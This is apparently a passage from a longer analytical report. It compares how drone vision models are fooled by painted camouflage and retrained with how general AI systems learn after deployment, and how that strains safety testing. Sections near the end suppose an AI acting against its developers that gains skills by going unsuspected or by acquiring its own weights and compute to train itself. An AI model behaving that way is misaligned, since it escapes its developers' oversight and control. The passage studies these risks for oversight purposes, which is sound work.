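A recognition model trains on a very large number of labelled pictures. It learns which colours, textures and outlines tend to go with a label such as "truck", and it may rely on features that a person would consider unimportant. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from UT Austin's Radionavigation Lab, calls the resulting weakness "brittleness".

In mid-2026 Russian crews began painting bold stripes on their trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, says in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the pictures used to train an AI model. Russian crews had tried something similar in 2023 by laying tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. An American military technology chief later said that many vision models then had difficulty recognising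 the planes.

Camouflage makes a model miss a real target, while a decoy such as an inflatable tank makes it report a false one, and the attacker may waste a drone on it. A new vehicle shape can also fool a model unintentionally. For example, when crews add a cage to a truck to protect it from drones, they change its outline, which could make the truck harder to recognise.

The stripes probably do little against the last stretch of flight. Once a pilot has selected a truck, the software only has to keep following that object, whatever it is. Humphreys said a person can easily see through the disguise. The paint mainly interferes with software that searches for targets and points them out, and this interference matters more if one pilot has to watch several drones at once. CSIS reports that AI can also spot decoys and camouflage that deceive people, though it lists both among the main problems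 for automatic recognition. Both can be true because people and models make different mistakes.

Developers could train a model to use a broader definition of a military truck, but Russian military vehicles share the roads with civilian ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy gave RFE/RL the example of a model trained to detect military buses, which nobody would want to detect school buses too. So the model has to stay narrow, which means retraining it when the targets change.

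### From footage to a new model

Most of Ukraine's training images come from DELTA, the military's digital battle-management system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a collection of five million labelled video frames, which the ministry keeps adding to. A private company could hardly build such a collection itself, so the ministry lets approved companies train their models on its platform, Avengers Labs.

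British companies are due to get access as well. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that they work inside a secure system and cannot download the pictures. Ukraine also delays releasing the data to protect people who are still fighting. A company that receives footage a month late trains its model on camouflage from a month earlier.

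The retrained model then has to be good enough to use and be installed on the drones. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers prefer small models trained on small sets of pictures because these run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. Fitting one company's kit to a new type of drone took several weeks to a month because each design needed manual adjustments. Updating drones that already have the kit should be faster, but somebody still has to load the new version onto the existing stock, much as the Marines installed threat loads vehicle by vehicle.

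None of these accounts gives the time between the first sighting of a new disguise and the arrival of a retrained model at the front. CSIS reports that engineers retrain "frequently". UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (October 2026) reports that new data arrive daily and that a technology can go from idea to field testing within weeks. Ruzic reports that Ukrainian developers send out software updates under fire. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian agency for defence start-ups, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to Russian camouflage but declined to give specifics. These reports are consistent with an interval of a few days, a few weeks or two months.

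Humphreys expected each paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain its models, and the Russians could then change the paint again. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared. If a Russian unit needs two days to repaint its trucks and Ukraine needs three weeks to retrain, the disguise works 91 percent of the time by the formula at the start of this report. If repainting also takes three weeks, because the paint has to reach a whole fleet, the figure falls to 50 percent.

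The published results don't show how well retraining keeps up with camouflage. In 2025 the ministry reported that its detection system found about 70 percent of enemy equipment in drone video, and in 2026 the figure was still 70 percent. Perhaps recognition and camouflage improved together, as bombs and countermeasures did in Afghanistan, or perhaps the ministry repeated an old number. The ministry also doesn't explain how it counted the targets the system missed.

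Retraining depends on having kept the footage. Russia relied heavily on Western servers, which made it hard to save video from all its drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. An analyst quoted there described Russia's systems for sharing such data as a "patchwork", mostly limited to higher commands. A country that hasn't stored its footage may therefore retrain more slowly than an opponent with equally good programmers.

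These drones fit the sceptical argument about AI in one respect. Their models are frozen and could not recover without help after the opponent made a cheap change. The drones stayed in use because people did the learning for them. But a recognition model on a cheap chip is much more limited than a general AI model. If someone tells a general model in one sentence that Russian trucks now have stripes, it can use that information immediately.

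### Four ways to change after release

A general AI system can gain new skills after release from the text it is given, from stored notes, from further training, or when its developer replaces it with a newer model. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Time needed | What it can add | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Seconds to minutes | Facts, formats and patterns, until the conversation ends | The AI, or anyone who gives it text |
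| Notes and retrieval | Minutes | Lasting facts, instructions and lessons that the model can already understand | The AI, if it has somewhere to store them |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to weeks | Lasting skills in the area of the new examples | Whoever has the weights, the examples and the computers |
| Newer model | Months from the start of work | Broad improvement in whatever the training covers | The developer |

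In-context learning works because a model computes each new word from all the text in its context window, which is the most it can take in at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a window of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a 300-page book. At that rate, newer windows of a million tokens hold about 2,300 pages. The model may still have trouble finding the right detail in that much text.

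An AI system can retain some of this by saving notes, because a search program can later put the relevant passages back into the context window. Many chatbots keep a summary of earlier conversations this way, and programmers give coding agents a file of instructions to read at the start of every session. When a long job fills the window, the software can compress hours of work into a few thousand tokens of key decisions and unfinished tasks.

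Compression discards most of what happened, so the model has to predict what will matter later, which is hard when opponents adapt. A failed attempt from last month may look worthless until the opponent drops the countermeasure that defeated it. Developers are trying to train models to do this better. The same essay describes Context-Folding, a method that trains an agent to work on part of a task separately and keep only a short summary of the result. It reduced the text the agent had to keep in view to about a tenth.

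The Mother of All Spreadsheets in Baghdad is a good comparison. Without people who already understood radio, it would have been of little use.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of new examples. It changes the weights, so the result lasts without anyone having to load a file. Retraining the drones' models is much the same thing on a small scale. Fine-tuning needs suitable examples, which may not exist yet if the opponent's change is new. It can also make the model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

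Some researchers want to make this kind of change automatic. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains two designs from Google. Titans adds a memory network that adjusts its own weights as the model reads, with larger adjustments for more surprising input. Hope lets different parts of a model change at different speeds, so new information can enter the fast parts first and gradually affect the slow ones.

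Titans and Hope both did well on tests that require a model to combine facts scattered through a very long text. After fine-tuning, Titans answered more than 90 percent of questions correctly with a million tokens of text, and Hope did so with ten million. The results show strong memory, but a model that can find and combine facts has not necessarily learned a new skill. The models were also small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Another experiment added part of the Hope design to an existing model with eight billion weights.

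Cost is another obstacle. A company saves money by serving many users at once from one shared set of weights, but it loses much of that saving if each user's copy learns different things. The essay therefore predicts that at first, either one update will serve many people or a large firm will pay for its own version.

### New models every few weeks

Replacing a model used to be a slow way to add skills, but the time between releases has become very short. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). The three gaps between those releases averaged about 16 days at most, less than half the six weeks that the French armed forces staff gave for a countermeasure in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* (September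 2026) gives a slower wartime rate, with changes every few months.

A lesson can take longer to get into a model than the time between releases. The same was true of American jammers in Iraq. Suppose a company releases a model every 16 days but needs six months for the work on each. If defenders take six weeks to counter a method, they can counter four in succession before a lesson from the start of those six months appears in a release. The models in a quick series may also be different sizes of one design, in which case four releases would represent fewer than four separate advances.

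A release also has only the skills that its developer trained into it. Ukrainian companies collect pictures of striped trucks because they want their drones to find such trucks. A developer would have no such reason to add the skills that an AI campaign lacked, unless those skills were also useful for ordinary work.

Developers decide when to train a model and whether to release it, so an AI acting against them could not rely on the next model for new skills. That model would be a separate system, perhaps with different aims, and the developer could use it for defence. The insurgents in Iraq would have faced a similar problem if they could have got new bomb triggers only from the US Army.

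There are two exceptions. If nobody suspected the AI, its developer might keep training it and give it new skills without knowing what they were for. The AI might also be able to do its own training, which would require a copy of the weights, enough computers and suitable examples. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a copy is sometimes easy to get, but the computers and examples are not. Otherwise, the AI would have to rely on context and notes, however fast the industry was moving.

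### Can notes do the work of training?

People who think notes are not enough accept that a model can look up almost any fact, but they doubt that notes can give it skills that depend on many connected ideas. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that changing the weights could let a model form new abstractions. A person who reads a good manual on flying FPV drones will still crash the first few. Practice changes the pilot in ways that are hard to write down, and a model that restarts from the same weights every day keeps only what it managed to put into words.

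One experiment with the Hope design gives this view some support. Researchers had models learn to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context. With ordinary in-context learning, a model lost much of its ability in the first language after learning the second. Adding parts whose weights updated at different speeds restored most of that ability, and the best version performed close to the level of a model that learned only one language.

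As the essay describes it, though, the experiment tested context without notes. It therefore shows that a crowded context can cause forgetting, at least in a fairly small model, but not whether notes would prevent it. A system with files could move the Manchu material out of its context while it worked on Kalamang and load it again later.

People who think existing methods may be enough expect notes and context windows to keep improving. A stronger base model also gets more out of the same notes because it needs less explanation, just as an engineer can act on a one-line description of a new trigger that would mean nothing to most people.

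Tools could also help a frozen model make up for skills it lacks. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use drones with automatic guidance in as little as 30 minutes to a day, while flying an ordinary FPV drone well takes many hours of practice. The software supplies the skill that the soldiers lack. Similarly, a frozen model that can write programs could store one for a task that it does badly itself. This would work best for tasks with a clear test of success, and less well for judging what an opponent will do next.

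A fair test would give two copies of one model the same long series of unfamiliar tasks. One copy would keep notes and tools, the other would update its weights, and researchers would see which improved more. The language experiment covers only part of this. Until someone runs the full test on a leading model, those who think notes are enough have the better case for rounds that depend on new information, which were the most common kind in both wars, while the doubters have the better case for skills far from anything in the model's training.

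The dispute may also stop mattering fairly soon. The essay argues that learning through weights could be closer than most people assume, and notes that Google's Jeff Dean has said the company could build Titans into future Gemini models. If such designs work at full size, an argument that relies on frozen weights would no longer apply to models that use them.

### Testing a model that keeps learning

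Developers test a model before release and rely on the results while people use it, which makes sense if the model stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in its paper on learning during deployment that these evaluations fail when a system keeps learning after release, because the system in use is no longer the one the developer tested.

A model's saved notes can change how it behaves before any of its weights change. A model that has worked for one company for six months may have thousands of notes about its tasks, colleagues and past failures. Testers who examine a fresh copy learn how the model behaves without those notes. They could write some realistic ones, but they would struggle to invent six months of experience, especially if the model could tell that the notes were false.

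Learning after release can also undo precautions taken during training. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This precaution protects much less if the model can find the material later and keep what it learns.

Safety testing is harder to organise when a model's weights keep changing. Suppose a model updates every week and a full set of safety tests takes two weeks. By the time the results arrive, the version tested is two updates old. If 1,000 companies each have their own version, there are 52,000 new versions a year. Developers would have to test only a sample, or only the updates that seem large, though a small update could still matter.

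Quick retraining has the same drawback in war. A recognition model that has learned to find striped trucks may have become worse at telling military vehicles from civilian ones, and nobody knows until someone tests it again. The Johns Hopkins engineers had to run the same kind of test for every new threat load.

Learning through notes is easier to supervise than learning through weight updates, because people can read the notes and see what changed, at least if there are not too many. Developers could restrict a model to learning through notes. But if models that update their weights do better work, companies will have a commercial reason to use them instead.
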